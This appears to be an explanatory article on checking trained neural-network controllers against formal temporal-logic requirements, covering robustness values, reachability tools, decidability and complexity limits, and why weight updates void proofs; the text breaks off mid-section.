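# Checking learned controllers against formal specifications after training

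## Learned controllers, formal requirements and what a check can show

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. Controllers range from simple thermostats to the complicated software that steers driverless cars. Engineers traditionally derived them by hand from equations describing the machine, but many now train neural networks instead. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and a training algorithm changes these weights until the network's actions receive a high numerical score.

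The people affected by the machine care about whether the car keeps clear of walls or how quickly it gets back on the road after leaving it, and rarely about the score itself. Computer scientists have built formal languages for stating such requirements exactly, along with methods for proving that a system meets them. These methods are hard to apply to trained networks, and any proof about a trained controller holds only under a list of conditions, some of which are easy to overlook.

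### The closed loop

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained steering controllers for a small racing car and then tried to prove them safe. The car drives round a square of corridors at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 metres per second. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, a device that sends out laser beams and measures the distance to whatever each beam hits first. Ten times a second the network takes in those distances and puts out a steering angle of at most 15 degrees to either side. The steering moves the car, the movement changes the distances, and the new distances determine the next steering angle. Engineers call the car, or a mathematical model of it, the plant. Plant and controller running together form the closed loop:

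xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(h(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the state at step t (position, speed and heading), h gives the LiDAR distances for that state, π is the controller (also called the policy), and f is the plant model, which gives the next state. One run of the loop produces a sequence of states called a trace.

The weights came from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm runs the car in simulation, scores every step with a reward function, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction expected to raise the total score. Even the smallest of these networks has about 5,500 weights, and each shift produces a slightly different controller. The reward was 10 points for every step without a crash, minus 0.05 times the square of the steering angle to encourage smooth driving, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. Ivanov and colleagues dropped the steering penalty in the bends, where it might have caused training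 to settle on a poor solution.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which a controller is trained to maximise the expected return. This is the average, over all the runs the controller might produce, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The requirement for the racing car was that it never come within 0.3 metres of either wall. A car that passes 0.1 metres from a wall without touching it breaks this requirement but loses no reward. Because the return is a sum over steps and an average over runs, good moments can also make up for bad ones, but no later behaviour can make up for breaking the requirement once.

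### Writing a requirement as a formula

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time. Its smallest formulas are inequalities, such as "speed is below 90". Larger formulas combine these using "not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until". Each temporal operator may have a time window. For example, "eventually" with the window [0,60] means "at some point from now to 60 steps from now".

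Every formula is either true or false of a trace, and it also has a robustness value, usually written ρ, which measures by how much the trace satisfies or violates it. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) is the usual reference. The rules below follow the textbook treatment in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026).

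| Formula | When it holds at time t | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ ≥ 0 | the quantity μ is zero or more | μ itself |
| not A | A fails | the value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two values |
| always[a,b] A | A holds at every time from t+a to t+b | the smallest value of A in the window |
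| eventually[a,b] A | A holds at some time from t+a to t+b | the largest value of A in the window |
| A until[a,b] B | B holds at some time in the window, and A holds up to then | for each time in the window, take the smaller of B's value there and A's lowest value so far; the result is the largest of these |

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) applies several rules to a driving policy in a video game, including "speed always below 90". Suppose a trace has speeds of 70, 85, 102 and 88. The margins below the limit are 20, 5, −12 and 2. Because the rule must hold at every point, the robustness value is the smallest margin, −12. The minus sign means the trace violates the rule, and 12 is the most by which the speed exceeds the limit. The average speed is 86.25, which is below the limit, so checking only the average would miss the violation. Robustness values can also be computed for hand-designed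 controllers. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) shows two of them against a ceiling of 1.1. One peaks just below the ceiling and has a value of +0.048, while the other overshoots it and has a value of −0.198.

A value of exactly zero does not show whether a requirement is satisfied. A car travelling at exactly 90 satisfies "at most 90" and violates "below 90", but the margin is zero in both cases. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) therefore treats zero as a boundary case that must be decided using the true-or-false definition.

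The rule "keep more than 0.3 metres from the wall until past the finish line" shows how *until* is evaluated. Suppose that over four samples the wall margins are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, and the line margins are −3, −1, 0.6 and 0.9. The value at each sample is the smaller of the line margin there and the lowest wall margin so far, which gives −3, −1, 0.2 and −0.1. The largest value is 0.2, which is positive, so the trace satisfies the rule. The car crossed the line at the third sample, so its distance from the wall after that doesn't matter.

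Rules with a recovery window nest one operator inside another. Sakano and colleagues also required that a car which leaves the track return within 60 steps, written as always (if off the track, then eventually[0,60] on the track). "If A then B" means "not A, or B". Let d be the car's distance from the edge of the track, positive inside and negative outside. Each step has a peak, which is the highest d between that step and 60 steps later, and the value of the whole formula is the lowest of these peaks.

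Suppose the window is two steps and d takes the values 1.0, 0.3, −0.4, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The peaks for the first four steps are 1.0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The smallest peak is 0.3, so the trace passes with a value of 0.3, although the car spent two steps on the grass. If the car has only one step to recover, the third peak becomes −0.2 and the trace fails. Under the rule "always on the track", the trace fails by 0.4.

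The calculation stopped at the fourth step because the fifth and sixth have no complete window after them. The same problem affects any rule that depends on later steps. Suppose the car leaves the track 20 steps before a recording ends and has not come back. A rule that gives it 60 steps to return has no final verdict, because 40 of those steps are missing. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the formula to compute how many later steps a verdict requires, which they call the formula's temporal depth, and their monitoring tool delays each verdict by that amount. Their basic definition for finite recordings instead cuts the window off where the data stop, which would count this car as a violator. Pass rates can therefore depend on the convention used, which matters when comparing two studies.

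Robustness values call for two further cautions. First, a trace can satisfy a rule without testing it, as when a car that never leaves the track satisfies the recovery rule. Yamaguchi and colleagues give a similar case, in which a system must answer every request within five steps but no request ever arrives. The ordinary robustness value is +1, and only a modified version, which treats the input as fixed, returns infinity and so shows that the trace tested nothing. Second, values for different formulas have no common scale. A margin of 5 kilometres per hour can't be meaningfully compared with a margin of 0.1 metres, yet "and" takes the smaller number regardless of units.

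### Two meanings of "robustness"

The robustness value is computed for a given trace and formula. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) explain that it measures how far one could disturb the recorded signal before the verdict changed. They worked with a close relative of STL and proved that the value from the min and max rules never overstates this distance. So if a trace satisfies the speed rule with a value of 5, every other trace whose speed differs from it by less than 5 at each moment also satisfies the rule. If one knows independently that all runs from nearby starting points stay within 3 of the simulated one, that single simulation shows that they all satisfy the rule, though establishing such a bound is the hard part.

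People who work on neural networks use "specification" to mean a property of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which a typical problem is to determine whether any change to a given image, of size at most a threshold ε, changes an image classifier's answer. The problem does not involve time or a plant.

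A controller can have one of these properties without the other. A network that always outputs a steering angle of zero is perfectly robust in the second sense, because disturbing its input never changes its output, but it will hit the wall at the first bend. Conversely, one clean lap with a wide margin is weak evidence about how the network would respond to slightly different readings. Ivanov and colleagues found large differences in this response between controllers that they had already proved safe under ideal sensing. When they deleted five LiDAR beams around the bend in simulation, one of these controllers got through safely in 24 per cent of runs and another in 83 per cent.

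### What a guarantee ranges over

A formal guarantee is a proof that every run in a stated collection satisfies the specification, and it does not cover runs outside that collection. For the racing car, the collection was all runs that start within a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the corridor and last 7 seconds, which is long enough to get round one bend and about halfway down the next corridor. The proof also assumes a fixed set of weights, the equations for the car's motion and a model of the LiDAR in which beams never reflect off shiny surfaces.

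Real LiDAR beams do reflect, and the car then gets a reading as if no wall were there. Ivanov and colleagues tested twelve of their controllers in a real corridor, running each one ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the corridor unmodified. With the surfaces covered, about one run in ten still ended in a crash, which they traced to LiDAR faults. In the unmodified corridor, one controller with a completed proof crashed in all ten runs, while another, whose proof attempt never finished, got round safely in eight. The completed proof was still correct, because it applied to a corridor without reflections.

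A requirement that must hold in "every" case can also cover choices made by other people. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition in which teams run proof tools on closed loops with neural network controllers. In one problem, the network advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. Some tools cannot follow so many branches, so the rules let them fix a single acceleration at each step. For one of the starting climb rates, the tool CORA verified the system when the pilot was assumed always to pick the middle acceleration and falsified it when the pilot was assumed always to pick the worst, so a reader who saw only "verified" would not know which assumption had been used.

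### Verified, falsified, unknown

Most such tools rely on reachability analysis. The tool begins with the set of all possible starting states. It computes a set containing every steering angle the network could output for those states, then a set containing every state the plant could be in at the next step. It repeats this until it reaches the end of the period being checked. The exact sets have complicated shapes, and for many plants no algorithm can compute them, so the tool encloses them in simpler shapes that may also contain states no real run reaches. This over-approximation tends to grow with each step.

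A proof attempt can therefore end in three ways. The result is "verified" if the enclosing sets never touch the forbidden region, because then no real run does either. It is "falsified" if the tool finds an actual run that breaks the rule. It is "unknown" if the enclosing sets overlap the forbidden region but the tool finds no run that enters it, or if the computation exceeds its time limit.

A result of "unknown" means that one attempt at a proof was inconclusive, and another may succeed. On a double pendulum in the 2026 competition, CORA returned "unknown" after about 6 seconds. CROWN-Reach verified the same controller against the same requirement in 67 seconds after cutting the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach did so in 14 minutes with 72 pieces. No one has yet verified the controller in a spacecraft docking problem for the full range of starting velocities. The simulated runs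 look well behaved, but CORA's enclosing set grows uncontrollably over time, and JuliaReach completed a proof only by halving that range. Ivanov and colleagues had similar difficulty with their car. Even after cutting the 20-centimetre starting strip into slices as thin as a millimetre, they could verify only seven of the twelve controllers with the smallest LiDAR input.

A claimed violation of a network property is easier to check than a claimed proof. Anyone can test the violation by feeding the offending input to the network, but accepting the proof means trusting or repeating the whole computation. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must therefore produce a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero, so "unknown" is the better answer when the result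 is in doubt.

### Access, and the right requirement

Reachability analysis is a white-box method that needs the network's weights and equations for the plant, and the equations can be the greater burden. For the racing car, the network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went on the car and its LiDAR, whose beams might strike any of several walls, so the tool had to follow each possibility separately. A black-box check uses only observed behaviour. Sakano and colleagues argue that regulators are often limited to such checks because they can watch a robot drive but cannot inspect its software. An assessor who has only traces can refute the claim that every run satisfies a rule by finding one violation, but even a thousand good traces do not prove it. Traces can also support an estimate of how often violations occur, if the assessor sampled the test runs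 sensibly.

These checks don't show whether the rule itself is a good one. Engineers commonly distinguish verification, which asks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which asks whether the specification captures what people need. Usage varies, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, apply "validation" to checks that give weaker assurance than proof. The distinction matters because a controller can meet its specification without doing what people need. A parked car always satisfies the speed limit. Less obviously, a car that spends 59 of every 60 steps on the grass satisfies the recovery rule, since from any moment off the track it is back on the track within the window, if only briefly. Both cars would pass verification. To rule out the second case, whoever writes the specification has to think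 of requiring the car to stay on the track for some time after it returns. Maler and Ničković give an example of a rule with this kind of requirement in a later article: after a trigger, a signal must fall below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300.

### During training, after training, at run time

One can also use a specification while the controller is still learning, for instance by using the robustness value as the reward. This is technically difficult because, as Bozkurt and colleagues point out, standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state, while the robustness value depends on the whole history of the run. Even when the training works, a high score on the formula in simulation does not prove that the controller satisfies the specification.

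A run-time monitor can watch the machine and hand control to a simple, trusted backup when something goes wrong. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe this as the approach for systems that are too complex to verify in advance. It requires a backup that is safe in the current situation, which is not obvious for a car in traffic. Any delay built into the formula also delays the monitor, so a monitor for the recovery rule cannot report a violation until the 60 steps have passed.

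Checking after training is the usual fallback, mainly because the weights are then fixed. A proof holds for only one set of weights, and proofs take a lot of computation. One of the racing-car controllers required 100 separate proofs, one for each slice of the starting strip, averaging 69 minutes each, or about 115 hours of processor time in total. Training changes the weights thousands of times, too often to repeat that computation after each change. Checking after training lets developers run the proofs once and use any training method they like. It also lets an outside assessor examine the controller that people will use.

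## What theory says about guarantees for learned controllers

Fixing the weights makes a proof possible in principle, but a tool may still be unable to find one. Mathematicians have proved limits on what any verification tool or training method can guarantee. How much each limit matters for a given machine depends on the assumptions behind it.

### No algorithm settles every case

A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model of a digital program connected to a physical process. It has a finite number of modes, each with its own rules for how the continuous variables change. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, give the example of a water tank. The water level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 with it in the other. The reachability problem is to determine whether any run of the automaton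 leads from a starting state to a given set of states. If that set contains every state a safety rule forbids and no run can reach it, the system is safe.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. In the conference version of the same work, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) showed that reachability is decidable for automata in which each variable changes at a rate within a given interval, no rule compares two variables, and the automaton resets a variable whenever its interval changes. They also showed that a single stopwatch, meaning a clock that the automaton can pause, makes reachability undecidable even if all the other variables are ordinary clocks.

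The proof uses the automaton to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose program can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. In a typical version of the construction, the automaton stores a count of u as a clock value proportional to 1/2ᵘ, so adding one to the count halves the clock value and subtracting one doubles it. The automaton reaches a certain mode exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide whether any two-counter machine halts.

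The construction needs perfect precision. To store a count of 50, a clock must hold, without error, a value about 10⁻¹⁵ times the value that represents zero. No physical clock can do that, so the theorem is about mathematical models and not directly about machines. But verification tools also work on mathematical models, so the limit applies fully to them.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that reachability is undecidable even for trivial plants. The paper considers controllers built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network has no memory of its own, but in a closed loop the plant feeds the result of each action back as the next input, so the network can use the plant's state as its memory. The loop can then simulate a two-counter machine, which makes reachability undecidable.

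Checking a rule over a limited time is decidable in some cases. Suppose the plant moves in discrete steps according to linear equations, and the rule covers only the next 20 steps. Chaining 20 copies of the network and the plant then gives a single larger ReLU network, and algorithms can answer any reachability question about that network, though perhaps slowly. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that for a non-linear plant that moves in continuous time, safety is undecidable even over a fixed period, whatever the controller is, and gives an aircraft collision-avoidance system as an example of such a plant.

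Undecidability doesn't rule out a proof about a particular controller, but it does mean that any tool that always stops and never gives a wrong verdict must sometimes answer "unknown". Tools that over-approximate give this answer when their enclosing sets are too large. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites the undecidability theorem to show that such failures are not a flaw in its definition of certified safety.

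Over-approximation can also prove that a controller is safe forever. Kresse and colleagues compute a set of boxes that encloses every state the loop could be in at each step. If all the boxes for one step lie inside the boxes for the step before, no later step can leave them. The controller is then safe forever if no box up to that point has touched the forbidden region. This containment may never happen, though. Henzinger and colleagues describe a system with just two clocks whose exact reachable set gains new states at every second step without end. For the automata they study, a search that keeps extending the reachable set will eventually find a violation if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

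### Checking the network alone is NP-complete

Leaving out the plant makes the problem decidable. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) study whether a given network has an input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. For a steering network, the first list might limit each LiDAR distance to a certain range, and the second might require steering left by more than 10 degrees. A "no" answer proves that the network never steers left that sharply when the readings are within those ranges.

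This problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if one can also translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time.

The obvious certificate is the offending input itself, which Katz and colleagues used in an earlier proof. Sälzer and Lange noticed that this proof didn't rule out inputs with so many digits that writing them down would take too long. They instead used a list of which ReLUs are active (passing their input through) and which are inactive (giving zero). Once the list is fixed, every part of the network is linear, and standard methods for linear inequalities can find an offending input in polynomial time or show that there is none for that list. So if any offending input exists,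 there is one of reasonable length, which also closes the gap in the earlier proof.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible lists, which is 2ⁿ for n ReLUs. In the 2026 competition run by Sasaki and colleagues, the system that advises pilots to climb or descend consists of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. Each network therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ lists, about 10³⁰. Most are irrelevant in practice, because many ReLUs stay on one side of zero over a small range of inputs. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, though the polynomial may be enormous.

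To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Sälzer and Lange translate 3-SAT into it. In 3-SAT one has to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then compute a clause:

or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

If at least one of the three values is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is 1. If all three are 0, the result is 0. The network adds the results for all clauses, and the output condition requires the total to equal the number of clauses.

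The inputs are real numbers, so setting all three values to one third also makes the clause evaluate to 1, although none of them is true. Katz and colleagues had tried to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange found that the proof still allowed some, and they repaired this part too. One way to exclude them is to restrict each input x to between 0 and 1 and have the network compute ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), the distance of x from ½. Requiring this distance to equal ½ then leaves 0 and 1 as the only allowed inputs.

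Reachability remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, or with only three different values for all the weights and biases. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that useful classes of networks with polynomial-time verification are unlikely to exist. The theorem assumes that each unit's response is piecewise linear, as a ReLU's is. The proof of membership in NP depends on listing the linear pieces, so it does not carry over to controllers with smooth units, such as two of Sasaki and colleagues' three controllers for a cart on a spring.

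NP-completeness is also a statement about the worst case. It rules out a polynomial-time method that works for all networks only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed the P versus NP question among the problems that AI had not solved.

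Until October 2026, one could use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue for the stronger claim that verifying a network takes exponential time. The hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI then refuted it with a new algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the main factor in the algorithm's running time is 2 to the power of O(n log log n / √log n), an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. The hypothesis can no longer support the claim about verification, but the claim might still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, results derived from the hypothesis do not become false when it fails.

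The refutation does not make verification tools faster. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm amounts to trying every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm also does not extend to NP problems in general. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, whose translation into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Translating a network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables would also add a great many, so there is little reason to expect a gain there either.

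### Learning a rule from experience

Verification starts from a finished controller and a model of the plant. A training algorithm often has no model and must learn how the plant responds by trial and error. Yang, Littman and Carbin asked which rules an algorithm can be sure of learning this way. Their rules are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL. LTL has "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", but its basic statements are either true or false at each step, its operators have no time windows, and its formulas describe traces that never end.

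*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) models the world as a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Each action taken in a given state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, which the learner does not know. The value of a policy is the probability that a run under it satisfies the LTL formula. A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any ε above 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, it returns with probability at least 1 − δ a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it uses must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must not depend on the unknown probabilities.

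Yang and colleagues proved that a PAC algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula has a finite horizon. A formula has a finite horizon if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any trace settle whether the trace satisfies it. "Safe now and at the next step" is an example, with H equal to 2. "Always safe" and "eventually at the goal" have infinite horizons, because no fixed number of steps settles every case.

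The impossibility half uses two environments that a learner can't tell apart. Both have three states, g, h and q, and every run starts in g. In the first, action 1 leads to h with a small probability p, and action 2 leads to q with the same probability. Otherwise, the learner stays in g. In the second, the two actions swap roles. There is no way back from h or q. The rule is "eventually reach h".

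The best policy always chooses the action that leads to h. It succeeds with probability 1 however small p is, since it has unlimited time. But if the learner sees no exit from g in its N samples, the data fit both environments equally well. Every run eventually leaves g, and the action that causes the exit leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so whichever policy the learner picks will fail at least half the time in at least one of them and won't be close to optimal there.

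The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC algorithm must therefore satisfy ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 samples if p is 0.01 and about 16,100 if p is 0.0001. The learner isn't given p, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment.

The same pair works for "never reach q". To cover all other infinite-horizon formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a repeating trace whose verdict could still change at any point. For example, a trace that is safe at every step satisfies "always safe", but an unsafe step at any point would reverse the verdict. They use the repeating part as g and arrange the remaining states so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching h. They also ran several published algorithms on environments of this kind. In the three-state example, the number of samples needed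 for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist when a lower bound on the environment's transition probabilities is known in advance. For example, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, that bound determines how long the learner must sample to have probably seen them all. Such a bound is plausible for a board game but harder to establish for a road, where rare events matter most.

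The impossibility result does not apply to most bounded STL rules. If every operator has a finite window and time moves in steps, the rule's temporal depth is finite, and one can write it out as a long LTL formula about true-or-false statements such as "the car is more than 0.3 metres from the wall". For the racing car's 7-second runs, the formula is a chain of about 70 such statements. The recovery rule's inner "eventually" has a window of 60 steps, but its outer "always" has no finite window, so the impossibility result applies unless one limits the rule to runs of a fixed length.

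Even for the bounded rules, the theorem has several limits. It assumes finitely many states, while a car's position, speed and heading vary continuously. Dividing each of four state variables into 100 values gives 100 million states, and a number of samples polynomial in 100 million may be too many to collect. The theorem shows that some algorithm has the guarantee, but not that the neural network training people use has it. It concerns the probability of satisfying a rule, so it doesn't cover an algorithm that maximises the average robustness value. A policy close to the best possible can also still be poor. If the best policy in a difficult environment satisfies the rule in 60 per cent of runs, a PAC algorithm may return one that satisfies it in 59 per cent.

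The theorem is also compatible with proofs about infinite horizons. The box method of Kresse and colleagues can prove that a particular controller is safe forever because it starts from equations for the plant, which a learner in the three-state example does not have.

### Why a weight update voids a proof

Suppose that a tool has proved a controller safe, and training then changes the weights slightly. Whether this change can do more than slight harm depends on how much the closed loop amplifies small differences, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

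Write F(x) for the state that follows x under the old controller and G(x) for the state that follows it under the new one. Assume that the update shifts the next state by at most d, so that |G(x) − F(x)| ≤ d for every state x that matters. Assume also that the old loop multiplies the distance between two states by at most L in each step, so that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y|. Now start both controllers from the same state, and let eₜ be the distance between their runs after t steps. At the next step the new run differs from the old one for two reasons. The loop has stretched the existing distance to at most L·eₜ, and the update has added at most d:

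eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + d

Since e₀ = 0, the distance is at most d after one step, d + Ld after two, and d + Ld + L²d after three. After T steps the sum is

e_T ≤ d(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = d(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

if L is not 1, and T·d if it is. With d = 0.001, the largest possible drift is as follows.

| Stretching factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
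| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |

Suppose the old proof covered 50 steps and showed that every run stays at least 0.5 away from the forbidden region, measured in the same way as the drift. With L = 0.9, the new runs stay within 0.01 of the old ones, so the proof still holds for the new controller. With L = 1.1, the bound on the drift is about 1.16, which exceeds the 0.5 margin. The old proof then covers only the first 41 steps of the new controller's runs, and someone has to redo it to cover the rest.

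A bound below the margin is sufficient for the new controller to be safe, but not necessary. The calculation assumes that every step stretches the difference as much as possible and that every shift pushes in the same direction, which rarely happens in real runs. The new runs may also drift away from the forbidden region.

Even a loop that shrinks differences gives only limited protection during training, because the shifts from successive updates can add up. With L = 0.9, fifty updates of 0.001 each could use up the whole margin of 0.5, and training makes thousands of updates. Finding d is also harder than measuring how far an update moves the weights, because d has to cover every state in the region, including those that no simulation has visited. For two ReLU networks, bounding the difference between their outputs is itself a network verification problem of the kind that Sälzer and Lange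 analysed.

For some controllers no useful d or L exists. The system that advises pilots picks the advisory with the highest score, so when two scores are almost equal, a tiny update can change the advice from "climb" to "descend". On the racing car, when a LiDAR beam passes the inner corner of a bend, a tiny change in the car's position can make the measured distance jump from the near wall to the far one, and the steering may change abruptly too. Kresse and colleagues warn that retraining changes a policy globally and may introduce new failures, so their repair method patches only selected regions of the state space.

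## Proofs about finished controllers

A small example with invented numbers shows how reachability analysis moves a set of states around the closed loop and why the set can grow too large for a proof.

### Moving a set round the loop

A cart stands on a straight track at position x, measured from the centre. At every step the controller outputs a displacement u, and the plant moves the cart to x + u. Suppose the trained network computes u = −0.5x, so each step halves the cart's distance from the centre. The cart may start anywhere between −1 and 1 and must always stay within 2 of the centre. The simplest kind of tool stores each set of possible positions as an interval.

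1. It takes the starting interval, −1 to 1.
2. It bounds the network's output over that interval, which gives −0.5 to 0.5.
3. It adds the two intervals, which puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5.
4. It compares this with the limit of 2 and finds no overlap with the forbidden region.
5. It repeats the calculation from the new interval and gets −2.25 to 2.25, which does overlap.

The tool has to return "unknown", although by then every real run is within 0.25 of the centre. The error comes from the addition, because the interval for u does not record which position produced which output. The tool therefore includes the case where a cart at 1 moves another 0.5 to the right, although the real network would move it to the left.

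Better tools track how the output depends on the position. CROWN, a method used in two of the tools that Sasaki and colleagues describe, bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. Suppose these bounds are −0.5x + 0.1 and −0.5x − 0.1. The next position then lies within 0.1 of 0.5x. The interval of possible positions shrinks from ±1 to ±0.6, then to ±0.4 and ±0.3, and the proof succeeds.

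Between control steps, the controller typically holds its output constant for about a tenth of a second while a real plant keeps moving according to its differential equations. The tool has to compute bounds that contain every state the plant could pass through in that time. Several tools do this with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

Proving a safety rule requires that no enclosing set touch the forbidden region. Proving that the controller reaches a goal requires a whole enclosing set to lie inside the goal, because an overlap would show only that some runs might get there. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) combines these conditions, certifying a set of starting states only if every later enclosing set stays in the safe region and the last one lies inside the goal.

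### Why the enclosing sets grow

Even a tool that computes exactly how a set moves can lose precision when it stores the result. This is called the wrapping effect. For a frictionless mass on a spring, with position and speed suitably scaled, the state moves in a circle round the origin. If the starting states form an upright square and each step is an eighth of a turn, the true set is always the same square, rotated. A tool that stores only upright boxes must enclose the tilted square in a box with sides √2 times as long. At the next step, the tool rotates that box and encloses it in another. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as long and 16 times as wide.

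Manganaris and colleagues attribute much of the error in early tools for neural controllers to boxes and the wrapping effect. Later tools use more flexible shapes, such as zonotopes. A zonotope is symmetrical and has flat sides that can tilt, so it fits the rotated square exactly. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) points out that shapes without dents are often still too loose, because a network's set of possible outputs is usually more complicated. It introduces a method based on zonotopes with curved sides, which the tool CORA now uses.

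ReLUs add their own error. If a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 3, its graph bends at zero, and many tools enclose the bent line in a triangle. At an input of 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. If the input ranges from 0.5 to 3, the graph has no bend in that range and there is no error. An exact method handles the two sides of each bend separately, which makes the stored set more complicated each time. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the number of ReLUs whose input range extends to both sides of zero depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of time steps.

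A tool can also enclose the set less often. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) contrasts "concrete" analysis, which computes a new enclosure after every step, with "symbolic" analysis, which treats several steps as one larger function and encloses only its result. Symbolic analysis gives tighter sets, but the combined function soon becomes too large to handle, which *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names as the approach's key challenge.

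The most common remedy is to cut the starting set into pieces and analyze each one separately. If the interval tool cuts the cart's starting positions into ten pieces, the computed range after one step shrinks from between −1.5 and 1.5 to between −0.6 and 0.6. A hundred pieces give −0.51 to 0.51, close to the true range of −0.5 to 0.5. But the computed range for each piece still widens by half at every step, so halving the width of the pieces delays the problem by less than two steps. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Cutting each of 12 variables into ten would make 10¹² pieces, so tools split only the variables that matter most.

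High dimension also limits another remedy, shrink wrapping, which folds the accumulated error back into the Taylor model so that later steps can track it. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) reports that the usual version works only in low dimensions, because in high dimensions the folding itself adds a great deal of error.

### One verifier for richer rules

Most of these tools check only whether the system avoids one region or reaches another, so they can't check a rule with nested time windows, such as the one that gives a car 60 steps to return to the track. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) turns the rule into a neural network, so that an existing network verifier can check any STL formula with bounded windows.

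The construction works because an STL robustness value consists of minima and maxima, and four ReLUs are enough to compute either:

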